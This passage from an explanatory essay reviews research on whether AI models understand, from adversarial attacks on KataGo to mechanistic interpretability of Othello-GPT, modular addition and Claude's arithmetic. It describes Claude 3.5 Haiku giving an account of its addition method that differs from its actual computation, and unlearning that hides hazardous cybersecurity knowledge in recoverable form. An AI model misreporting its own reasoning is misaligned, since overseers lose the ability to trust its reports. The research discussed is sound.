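The search evidently restored information that shuffling had removed, in a form that models outside the search could use. Duan and colleagues don't report how well people read the garbled passages, and a patient person might recover some of them from the surviving words. They also trained models on garbled instructions paired with normal answers, and these did about as well as models trained on the originals. That result is harder to interpret, because a small Llama model scored 60% on one common-sense test when trained with blank instructions and 58% when trained with garbled ones. The model trained on garbled instructions may therefore have learned mainly from the answers.

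In a more disputed example from 2025, Cloud and others told a model to be obsessed with cats, had it continue number sequences, and trained a second model on the numbers it produced. The second model sometimes also showed a preference for cats. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes this to LoRA, a training method that adjusts only a small set of added weights.

### Reading sex from the retina

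Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks to predict risk factors for heart disease, including the patient's sex, using photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. The network separated men from women with an AUC of 0.97, where guessing would give 0.5, both on 12,026 other patients and on a second group of 999. Eye doctors knew of no feature that distinguished men's retinas from women's, so an exam for eye doctors would not have included this task. The network's answers were easy to mark because the patients' records gave their sex.

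To see which parts of the image mattered, the researchers trained smaller networks that highlight the regions they rely on. When predicting sex, these networks mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The highlighting doesn't show what differs there between the sexes, and in March 2026 *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* still described the features behind the prediction as elusive.

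Both of Poplin and colleagues' test groups came from the same sources as their training photographs, and other studies got weaker results. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) got an AUC of 0.93 on their original data. On photographs from another source, their model was right 78.6% of the time, and only 69.4% when disease affected the centre of the retina. In *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021) trained networks on 135,667 images from a varied group of patients and got an AUC of 0.80. A 2025 study, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, predicted sex successfully with a small training set of diabetic patients, and cites evidence that eye doctors do no better than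 chance. So the signal seems to be real, but 0.97 is probably too optimistic for an ordinary clinic.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became much stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for ideas in AlphaZero's network that people lacked but could learn. They searched its activations for directions that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. They kept a direction only if examples of it helped another network choose AlphaZero's moves and patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than patterns from human games did.

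Four grandmasters then solved chess positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

In one position, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The advanced pawn was a weakness that made a later queen sacrifice work. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster called the move clever. A puzzle book with answers written by humans might well have given e3 as the solution.

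Each grandmaster attempted only 12 or 16 positions at each stage, so the fourth player's improvement amounts to one position. Together, the four went from 13 correct out of 52 to 24. No comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, and the later positions may have been easier. The players' comments do suggest that they understood at least some of the ideas. If so, people can grasp those ideas, which were missing from human chess only because nobody had found them. Next-token prediction looks different, since hours of practice hardly helped people improve.

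### Can people tell what the machine sees?

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, questioned whether machines that misclassify strange images see something people can't. They used "fooling images", abstract patterns that a network confidently labels as objects such as bagels or pinwheels. In the first experiment, participants saw 48 of these images and guessed which of two labels the machine had chosen. Participants were right 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. People also did better than chance in all seven further experiments, which covered other kinds of image, including altered digits and what looked like television static.

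Zhou and Firestone point out that people can say a cloud looks like a dog without believing it is one. The network can't make this distinction, because it has to pick a label from its list. A person forced to pick from the same list might also call an orange-yellow blob a bagel.

In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data and found much weaker agreement. When people chose from all 48 labels, nearly 90% of them beat chance, but they matched the machine on only about 10% of the images, where guessing would give 2%. None of the 335 people in those experiments matched it on half the images. In a new experiment with four labels per image, people matched the machine 49.8% of the time when the other three labels were random, and 28.5% when they were plausible. For example, an orange curve that the network called a volcano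 could equally be a lighter, a missile or a table lamp. People seem to have used colour and rough shape to rule out bad answers, while the network was over 99% confident in one label out of a thousand.

Neither study contradicts Ilyas and colleagues, whose altered photographs looked almost identical to the originals. Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could decipher such faint changes, but suggested that this might be due to the limits of human eyesight. If so, the machine has finer vision than we do, and its idea of a cat might still be much like ours.

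### Beating a superhuman Go program

KataGo plays Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture stones, far better than any human professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it. The new program won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, but loses to human amateurs. It gets KataGo to build a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

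People can use the strategy too. One of the researchers, a Go expert but no match for KataGo in ordinary play, learned it from the game records. Without a computer's help, the researcher won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. Other people have since beaten several leading Go programs the same way.

KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training, and the original attack soon stopped working. But *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that new versions of the attack won 65% of games against a retrained KataGo and 56% against a later one, which examined 65,536 positions per move. The paper describes these rings as easy for a human to handle correctly.

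### A different competence or a weaker one?

KataGo beats professionals but loses a ring of stones that an amateur would save. If it had less of the professionals' skill, it would struggle first with the positions they find hardest, so its method can't be just a stronger or weaker version of the human one. The failed repairs suggest that the method is also defective. Training on examples of the attack protected KataGo from one version, but slightly different rings beat it again. If KataGo understood capture in general and had just never seen a ring, a modest number of examples should have fixed the problem for rings of every shape. The new attacks won less often, so the training may have fixed part of the problem.

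People have blind spots as well. Zhou and Firestone mention an experiment in which people mistook an altered dog for a cat after seeing it for 63 milliseconds. This doesn't show that they can't recognise dogs, because a longer look would presumably correct the mistake. More time helps KataGo much less, so lack of time is a poor explanation for its losses. It lost 72% of 50 games even when it examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer.

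For hidden patterns in images, the most useful evidence comes from testing the ability on data that someone else collected in another way. Retinal prediction still works on such data, though less accurately. Ilyas and colleagues tested their classifiers on ordinary photographs from the same collections as the training photographs. If accuracy held up on new photographs taken with other cameras, that would suggest the networks had learned something about cats and dogs in general, whereas a fall to chance would mean they had probably learned quirks of those collections.

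A similar test could show why models predict text better than people do. It would use newly written stories about invented people and places, where remembered facts would help much less. If most of the models' advantage disappeared, that advantage would have come largely from memory. Such memory would still be an ability people lack, but it would be weak evidence that the models understand language better.

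How much a gap matters also depends on who chooses the inputs. A professional who uses KataGo to review ordinary games will rarely see it misjudge a ring of stones, but an opponent who knows about this weakness can set up a ring in every game.

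## What can be learned by looking inside a model?

KataGo's losses show that it misjudges rings of stones, but not what it computes when it does so. To learn that, researchers have to examine its activations and weights, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. They can record every number a network computes, change any of them, and run the network again, which gives them much better access than neuroscientists have to a living brain. But it is hard to work out what the numbers mean.

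The easiest method is to check whether a model's activations contain some piece of information. A stronger method is to change the activations and see whether the output changes as predicted. The most demanding is to work out the whole computation step by step. Researchers have tried all three on a model that plays the board game Othello.

### Finding the board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A square can change hands many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds it.

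In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and others trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game from the moves before it. They didn't give it the rules or tell it that there was a board. They chose Othello because the rules are simple but there are far too many possible games to memorise. In one test, they removed every game with a certain opening from the training data, about a quarter of all possible games, and the model still made legal moves in those games.

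The model might have been tracking the board, or it might have found cruder patterns in the lists. To find out, the researchers used probes. A probe is a small program that learns to predict a property from a network's activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

score = w · x + b

Here x is the list of activations and w is a list of weights that the probe learns. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results, and b is a constant. A positive score means the property is present.

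Li and others trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes did badly, but probes that were small neural networks were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time. A year later, Neel Nanda and others reported a simpler description in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). Linear probes were almost perfect when trained to classify discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white, where "mine" means belonging to the player about to move. A black disc is "mine" on Black's turn and "yours" on White's. The first linear probes had failed because the researchers had chosen the wrong categories. To recover a disc's colour, a probe has to combine ownership with whose turn it is, and a weighted sum can't do that.

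A successful probe can also mislead. Othello-GPT's activations contain information about the moves, so a powerful enough probe might compute the board from them even if the model doesn't. To check for this problem, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) also trained probes on a control task with random labels, which a probe can learn only by memorising them. It defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose a complicated probe gets 97% on real grammatical labels and 92% on random ones. Its selectivity is only 5 points, so the 97% is weak evidence about the model. A simple probe that gets 96% and 70% is much better evidence. In the paper's tests on identifying parts of speech, linear probes were about as accurate as small neural networks and more selective.

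Controls also matter for claims about the shape of a representation. Beckmann and Queloz plotted the directions that the Othello probes had learned and found that neighbouring squares had neighbouring directions, so the plot roughly reproduced the board's grid. But Li and others had found a weaker, more jumbled grid even when they trained probes on random combinations of the moves, so the probing method may have produced some of the pattern.

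Even a selective probe shows only that information is present. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, you might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent the word. Probing tests only the first of three conditions they cite for a pattern of activations to represent something, which is that the pattern carries information about the thing. The pattern must also influence behaviour in a way that suits the task, and it must be possible for the model to get the thing wrong.

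### Changing the board

To test whether Othello-GPT used its internal representation of the board, Li and others altered its activations to change the colour of a disc in that representation. The model then chose moves that were legal on the altered board but illegal on the real one. Nanda and others got a similar result by erasing a disc. These experiments meet the second condition and arguably the third, since the model represented the board incorrectly and chose moves based on that error.

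Interventions can also show which parts of a representation matter for a particular decision. Li and others measured how much the model's preferred move depended on each square. A version trained on random legal games depended mainly on the squares that made the move legal. A version trained on championship games was also sensitive to distant squares, as an expert player would be. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained newer and larger models on the game and found very similar internal boards.

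Activation patching is a common method for studying how models process ordinary language. A researcher runs a model on "The capital of France is" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The capital of Germany is" but replaces one component's activations with those saved from the first run. If the answer changes from Berlin to Paris, that component probably carries information that the model uses to choose the capital. The answer should change in the specific way the hypothesis predicts, because an intervention can push a network into a state it would never reach by itself. A change to gibberish would show only that the intervention had disrupted the model.

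*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (November 2026) combined probing with patching. The researchers took activations from different points in a model's written reasoning and patched them into runs where it had to answer directly. They then trained probes to predict which patches would lead to the right answer. Patches from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe might have succeeded just by detecting where an activation came from. To rule this out, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUC for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model. The activations therefore contained some information, beyond their position in the reasoning, about whether patching them in would help.

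### Working out how the model finds the board

Probing and patching don't reveal how Othello-GPT works out the board from a list of moves. Researchers who analysed the model's individual units in 2024 found a large collection of local rules, whereas a person would apply one rule for trapping discs in every direction. One of the model's rules, for example, applies only if someone has just played on A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4, and it marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. Other units track how far the game has gone and favour moves that tend to be legal late on, such as those at the edge.

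The model represents the board and uses that representation, but it doesn't seem to contain the rules of Othello in the compact form that a person learns. It also relies on the representation less in the last few moves. Nanda and others suggested that simpler rules of thumb may be enough once few squares are left. An examiner who stopped after the intervention experiments would probably have imagined a much tidier mechanism.

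### Addition modulo 113

Researchers have reverse-engineered simpler networks much more completely. The best-known example is the modular addition network that kept making mistakes because memorised answers interfered with its general method. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more. For example, 55 + 71 = 126, and 126 − 113 = 13.

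There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and the network trained on 30% of them, or about 3,830. A table of memorised sums would answer those correctly but have no answers for the other 8,900 or so. For a long time, the network scored much like such a table. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the unseen sums right.

By then it was treating the numbers as positions on a dial. Its method has four steps:

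1. Turn each number into an angle, wa or wb, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. Record the sine and cosine of each angle.
2. Combine them using two trigonometric identities:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. Give every possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum. A third identity yields this score from the results of step 2:

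   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

4. Repeat this for several values of k, add up the scores, and choose the answer with the highest total.

To see it work on 55 + 71, take k = 1. Each unit is then 360° ÷ 113 ≈ 3.186°, so 55 becomes 175.2° and 71 becomes 226.2°. The identities give

cos(w(a + b)) = (−0.9965)(−0.6922) − (0.0833)(−0.7217) = 0.7499

sin(w(a + b)) = (0.0833)(−0.6922) + (−0.9965)(−0.7217) = 0.6615

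These are the cosine and sine of 41.4°, which is the position of 13 on the dial. The network never has to subtract 113, because the two angles add up to 401.4°, a full turn plus 41.4°.

However, one dial isn't precise enough, because the answer 14 is only 3.186° away from 13 and scores nearly as high. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined most closely used five dials, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With k = 14, neighbouring numbers are about 45° apart. If the five dials count equally, the scores for 55 + 71 are as follows.

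| Possible answer | Score with k = 1 | Total score on the network's five dials |
|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 14 | 0.998 | −1.97 |
| 29 | 0.630 | 2.59 |

On these five dials, no wrong answer scores higher than 29 does. Each dial gives some wrong answers almost the same score as the right one, but those answers differ from dial to dial.

Nanda and colleagues had several kinds of evidence that the network used this method. They replaced the activations of 433 of its 512 units with simple formulas based on sines and cosines, and its accuracy didn't change. When they removed any of the five values of k from its output, its errors became much larger, but when they removed everything else, its errors became smaller. A description of a network is much better supported if researchers can use it to replace most of the units without affecting accuracy than if it only fits the network's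 answers.

Nanda and colleagues also traced how the general method developed while the memorised answers still hid it, between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data. They did this by checking how well the network did using only the five values of k. However, they had identified those values from the finished network, and they could not predict when the network's scores on unseen sums would jump.

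### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained many networks on addition modulo 59 and found that they did not all learn the same method. Some used the method above, which the researchers call the Clock. Others placed the numbers on a circle in the same way but then used a different algorithm, called the Pizza.

The Pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between the two numbers. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 6 and 10 all add up to 4. The midpoints of the first two pairs lie in the direction of 2, and the midpoint of the third lies on the opposite side, in the direction of 8, so all three are on the line through 2 and 8. Each possible sum has its own line, and the regions closest to the lines look like slices of pizza. The network finds the sum by working out which pair of opposite slices the midpoint falls in.

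This fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, but the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. The formulas for the scores show the same weakness:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the second formula shrinks towards zero as the numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. Networks compensate by using several circles, because numbers opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a Pizza network to one circle, its accuracy fell from 100% to 32.8%. With three circles it got 91.4%, while a Clock network got 100%.

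Both algorithms were always right, so an examiner who saw only the complete networks' answers couldn't tell them apart. Seeing the score for every possible answer would provide a clue, because a Pizza network's score for the right answer depends on the distance between the two numbers. So the line between behavioural and internal evidence depends partly on how much of the output the examiner can see.

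Which algorithm a network learned depended largely on its design. The Clock requires multiplication, which a network can do with attention, the mechanism that language models use to move information between tokens. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the role of attention, networks switched fairly abruptly to the Pizza, which requires only averages and absolute values. Many networks learned neither algorithm, as only 34% of the one-layer networks that mastered the task arranged the numbers in circles. The researchers left the other methods largely unexplained.

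Whether these count as different algorithms may depend on how much detail we consider. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single, more abstract algorithm behind the various solutions. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (June 2026) found that the numbers inside networks that multiply show a simple pattern once they are put in a different order. Researchers had not seen this pattern, so they had thought that networks multiply in a messier way than they add.

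The network uses the same trick as logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. In arithmetic modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For example, 6 is 3³ and 5 is 3⁵, so multiplying them means adding the exponents to get 3⁸. The powers of 3 repeat every six steps, so 3⁸ equals 3², which is 2. Multiplying directly gives the same answer, since 6 × 5 = 30, which leaves 2 when divided by 7. The network adds the exponents on a dial, much as other networks add ordinary numbers. This mechanism is orderly, but the way the earlier researchers looked at it hid the order.

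### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Large language models learn arithmetic alongside everything else, so their methods are harder to isolate. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and others at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Several calculations run in parallel. One gives a rough total of about 92. Others work on the final digits, and one of these shows that the total ends in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and Claude answers 95.

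When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. That method works, but it isn't the one the researchers found inside the model. Claude presumably learned to explain addition from explanations that people had written. It learned to add because training adjusted its weights until they produced the right totals, which didn't require its explanation to match its calculation.

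The Claude result is a reason to doubt a model's account of its own method, including the rules that models stated for Mitchell's grid puzzles. But written reasoning can still affect the answer, for instance if a model writes down the carried 1 before it gives the total. People's accounts of their own thinking are imperfect too, and few could say how they know that 6 + 9 is 15.

The result also doesn't show that Claude fails to understand addition. Estimating a total and checking its last digit is a sensible method that works for sums the model has never seen. It is less unified than the school method, though, and an error in one calculation could make the answer wrong even if the others were correct.

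### Two networks that draw the same skull

In all these examples, a new question might still distinguish a good mechanism from a poor one. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks for which no such question exists. Each network draws a single picture of a skull by taking the position of a pixel as input and giving its colour as output. The picture therefore shows the network's output for every input it could be tested on, and the two networks' pictures are effectively identical.

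The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. The site showed 15 pictures at a time, the visitor chose one or more, and the site produced altered versions of the networks that drew them. Visitors followed whatever looked interesting, a process Kumar and colleagues call open-ended search. To make the second network, they copied the arrangement of the first, gave it random weights, and trained it to draw the same skull. They used gradient descent, the usual training method, which repeatedly changes the weights in whatever direction reduces the error.

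Because the input is just a position, the researchers could also draw a picture of how each hidden unit responds to every input. In the evolved network, symmetrical patterns appear in the early layers, and later units correspond to parts of the skull such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the pictures look like a patchwork, and their two sides don't match until the final layer.

The researchers then changed one weight at a time. In the evolved network, one weight controlled the height of the mouth, and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, such changes distorted the picture and usually destroyed its symmetry. The researchers call the trained network's organisation "fractured" because it stores what should be one piece of information in several places, and "entangled" because changing one feature disturbs others.

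Kumar and colleagues found that the trained skull network still looked disorderly when they searched for a better way to describe its units. It also looked disorderly when they changed many weights at once in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on how the units are described. Both checks address the objection, prompted by the multiplication networks, that the trained skull network might look orderly from another point of view.

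Looking inside a network lets us predict what will happen when someone changes it, which its outputs can't show. Kumar and colleagues argue that internal structure also affects learning, because learning consists of changing weights. The evolved network should learn to draw a different face more easily, since many small changes to its weights already produce sensible faces. This is plausible, but single-weight changes are only indirect evidence about how a network would learn.

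This result may not carry over to large models. A network that draws one picture is never given an input from outside its training, so a patchwork structure doesn't hurt its performance. The modular addition network was tested on sums that weren't in its training, and it was trained with a penalty for large weights, which favours compact methods. Both networks learned by gradient descent, but the addition network replaced its memorised answers with a general method, so gradient descent can evidently produce either kind of organisation. The people who used Picbreeder may also have favoured symmetry, which appeared in the skull's ancestors long before the skull did.

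Kumar and colleagues accept that more data may lead a network to unify its representations. They point out that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers, but gave the wrong total for the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese in all three attempts. GPT-4 could do both. We can't tell from its better answers whether GPT-4 had one general method or just more special cases. The skull shows that both are possible, but not which is more common in large models. Othello-GPT's local rules and Claude's parallel calculations are better evidence on this, because those systems were trained on many varied examples.

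### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz use findings like these to distinguish three tiers of understanding. Each requires a different kind of internal organisation.

| Tier | What the model needs | Main example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | One internal feature that connects different descriptions of the same thing | A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet |
| State of the world | Connections between features that match the facts and can change when the facts do | Othello-GPT's board |
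| Principled | One procedure that produces many separate facts | The modular addition network |

A feature in this sense is usually a direction in the space of a layer's activations, like the direction w in a linear probe. A layer can represent many more features than it has units, so single units are hard to interpret. Researchers at Anthropic found the bridge feature with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent each set of activations as a combination of a few features from a very long list. The feature responded to pictures of the bridge and to mentions of it in several languages. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

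The evidence for the first tier therefore includes an intervention in a large commercial model, while the evidence for the highest tier is much more complete but comes from a one-layer network that only does addition. Beckmann and Queloz mention more complicated mechanisms in large models, including one in Claude 3.5 Haiku that detects when a line of text is about to reach its maximum length. These mechanisms make it less likely that only toy networks develop general procedures. But nobody has described a large model as completely as Nanda and colleagues described theirs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn that the gap between what models can do and what researchers know about how they do it may widen as models grow.

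Beckmann and Queloz describe a large model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms rather than placing it on a single tier. Their comparison with a jury rests on the same idea, and some direct evidence supports it. In 2025 Merullo and others removed the weights that mattered only for a few particular inputs. The model became much worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but it largely kept its ability to reason logically. This suggests that memory and reasoning depend on partly separate weights. It also helps explain how a model could resemble Block's lookup machine on one question and not on the next.

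There is also evidence that other mechanisms can override a sound one. Researchers have found a mechanism that correctly tracks the form of a logical argument regardless of its content. Yet models are less likely to accept a valid argument with absurd premises, such as "all vegetations are institutions", because other mechanisms respond to the content. To credit a model with understanding on a particular question, an examiner would have to show that the sound mechanism produced the answer, not just that the model contains the mechanism.

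## Which internal structures would count as understanding, and can they be identified?

After working out how a model produces its answers, an examiner still has to decide whether that method amounts to understanding. Millière and Rathkopf reject the obvious human standard, on which a model understands addition if it adds as people do, and call the bias behind it mechanistic chauvinism. A mechanistic chauvinist concludes that a model's method can't be general solely because it differs from the human one, even when the model does at least as well as people.

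They would rather judge a computation by its generality and flexibility. By that standard, a model with a general method for addition is competent even if no person has ever added that way, while a model that relies on an enormous table of memorised sums is not, because the table is useless for any sum it lacks.

People are the only undisputed example of thinkers who use language, and models learn from text people wrote, so one might argue that we have no other yardstick. Millière and Rathkopf accept that research has to start from human abilities, but they use them as a guide to what to look for, not as a list of requirements. If the definition of an ability included how brains carry it out, a silicon machine would lack it by definition, and experiments would be irrelevant. To avoid this, they compare algorithms and ignore what the systems are made of.

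This standard is easy to apply to a memorised table but harder to apply to real networks. The network that adds modulo 113 treats numbers as positions on dials and adds them using sines and cosines. People don't learn to add this way, but the method works for practically every possible sum, so it is certainly general. It is less clear that it is flexible. A student who understood clock arithmetic could go on to add three numbers, or switch to a clock with 114 hours, and this network can't do either. An examiner therefore has to specify which problems a method must cover before calling it general, because this one covers sums modulo 113 but very little of the rest of arithmetic.

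### A bag of heuristics

Some language models seem to do arithmetic with a large collection of narrow rules rather than a table or a general method. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, mainly Llama3-8B. They gave Llama3-8B prompts such as "226 − 68 =", with each number a single token, and used activation patching to find which parts of the model mattered. These parts accounted for 96% of its performance. In the second half of the layers, about 200 units per layer (1.5%) were enough to produce the right answers.

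The researchers then plotted how each of these units responded to every pair of numbers. One unit was active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to patterns such as an even first number. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important units to some simple pattern. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection a "bag of heuristics".

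Rules this crude can still give an exact answer when they overlap. A unit that favours whole numbers from 150 to 180 leaves 31 possible answers. If another unit favours numbers ending in 8, and a third favours numbers from 140 to 165, only 158 fits all three, which is the correct answer to 226 − 68.

To check that the model relied on these rules, the researchers switched units off. Removing every unit for one pattern lowered accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and usually lowered it less on other problems. Accuracy didn't fall to zero, partly because each problem depends on several patterns at once. In a second model, Pythia, they switched off 25 units per layer whose patterns fitted a particular problem, and accuracy fell close to zero at every stage of training they examined. Unlike the modular addition network, Pythia showed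 no sign of ever having used another method.

Does a bag of heuristics amount to understanding addition? It isn't a memorised table. There are 501,501 ways to add two whole numbers and get a total of 1,000 or less, and only about 3,200 units do most of the computation, so each must contribute to many sums. But the heuristics don't guarantee the right answer, and in Llama3-8B they sometimes produce a wrong one.

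The dial network and the heuristics both add up many small contributions. In the dial network, one formula describes the scores on every dial, and it gives the correct answer the highest total for any two numbers. The heuristics lack that guarantee because no such formula covers them all.

This makes the model's mistakes hard to predict. The problems it got wrong had more matching units, on average, than the ones it got right, but those units gave the correct answer slightly less support in total. Nikankin and colleagues had suspected instead that too few rules covered those problems. A child who forgets to carry fails on an easily recognised set of sums, but finding the gaps in a bag of heuristics without looking inside the model would take far more questions.

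Llama3-8B deserves some credit for addition by Millière and Rathkopf's standard, but less than a system with a general method. In the model's defence, people also rely on narrow memorised pieces. The school method requires knowing the 100 sums of two single digits by heart, and it is general because it applies them column by column. A model that writes out its working could be general in the same way, even if it finds each column's total with heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues tested only immediate answers, from models that are now old. They also note that a model that receives numbers one digit at a time might work differently.

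### A sound method that the model rarely uses

A model can also contain a general method that rarely determines its answers because other mechanisms override it. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, so interference doesn't remove it. Taken literally, their definition allows a model to be competent at something it almost always gets wrong.

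Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous facts about cybersecurity. This training lowers a model's score on a test of those facts, but most of the methods that Shone and Dunlap tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. The difference may not matter to someone who just wants an answer, but it matters to someone worried about misuse, because another person might find a way to recover the hidden facts.

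Both descriptions of the model are correct, and an examiner can report separately what the model contains and how often that affects its answers. The account of what it contains is only as reliable as the methods used to identify it.

### An intervention that works for the wrong reason

In 2024 Aleksandar Makelov and others showed that changing a representation can alter the output as a researcher predicted, even when the model doesn't normally use that representation.

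A network with three units is enough to show how. It takes in a number and has to return the same number. Units 1 and 3 copy the input, and unit 2 is always zero. The network then computes

output = 2 × unit 2 + unit 3

and ignores unit 1. Suppose a researcher thinks that the network stores the number as the average of units 1 and 2. To test this, the researcher gives it the number 3, then raises both units by the same amount until their average is what it would be for 7.

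| Situation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Average of units 1 and 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input is 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Input is 7 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 3.5 | 7 |
| Input is 3, after the change | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 7 |

The output becomes 7, as the researcher predicted, but the network really relies on unit 3. The average follows the input only because of unit 1, which has no effect on the output. The change affects the output only through unit 2, which never varies in normal use.

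The researcher could catch this by leaving out the part of the change that the rest of the network ignores. Only unit 2 would remain, and since it is zero for both inputs, copying its value from one run to the other would do nothing. The researcher could also notice that the experiment had set unit 2 to a value it never otherwise takes.

Zhengxuan Wu and others replied that some sensible explanations would count as illusions under the definition in Makelov's paper. They blamed the illusions found in practice on how researchers had trained and evaluated their search for representations. Millière and Rathkopf cite Makelov's result as a warning against projecting human ideas onto a model, since a researcher who searches for a familiar concept may find it whether or not the model uses it.

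### Several explanations for one network

In 2025 Maxime Méloux and others asked whether the usual criteria of interpretability research identify a single explanation of what a network does. They trained small networks on simple logical functions and checked every candidate explanation against those criteria. Often, several explanations met them. Different groups of units could each reproduce a network's behaviour, and different algorithms could each match the same network.

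Suppose a network has to say whether exactly one of two switches is on. It could check that at least one is on and that they aren't both on. Or it could check whether only the left switch is on or only the right one is. Now suppose the network contains units for both methods and answers yes if either method does. One researcher removes the units for the second method, finds that the network still gets everything right, and concludes that it uses the first. Another removes the units for the first method, gets the same result, and concludes that it uses the second.

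These two researchers could settle the matter by trying each other's experiment, which would show that the network has both methods. In other cases, no experiment could distinguish between two descriptions. For example, a unit that is active only when both its inputs are active computes "and" if activity stands for "true", but "or" if activity stands for "false". Both descriptions predict the same activity in every situation, so an examiner has little reason to care which one is correct.

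Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that there must be one correct explanation. Biologists study molecules, cells and whole organisms without treating one level as the real mechanism. A sparse autoencoder may find one broad feature or several finer ones, depending on the researcher's settings, and many researchers regard this as a defect. Williams and colleagues would instead ask which version better helps someone explain, predict or change what the model does. Méloux and others also suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it meets such practical standards.

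This reply works when the explanations differ only in level of detail, but not when they disagree about something the examiner wants to know. For example, "the model has memorised these sums" and "the model has a method for any sum" lead to different predictions about a new sum, so they can't both be right.

### A dictionary that fits anything

To claim that a network carries out an algorithm, a researcher needs a mapping from the network's activations to the algorithm's steps. Denis Sutter and others proved in 2025 that if this mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, it can match almost any algorithm to a network under fairly mild assumptions.

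The two switches also illustrate this result. If a network's first layer gives each combination of switches its own number, and later layers turn that number into an answer, a researcher can write a dictionary for whichever method they have in mind.

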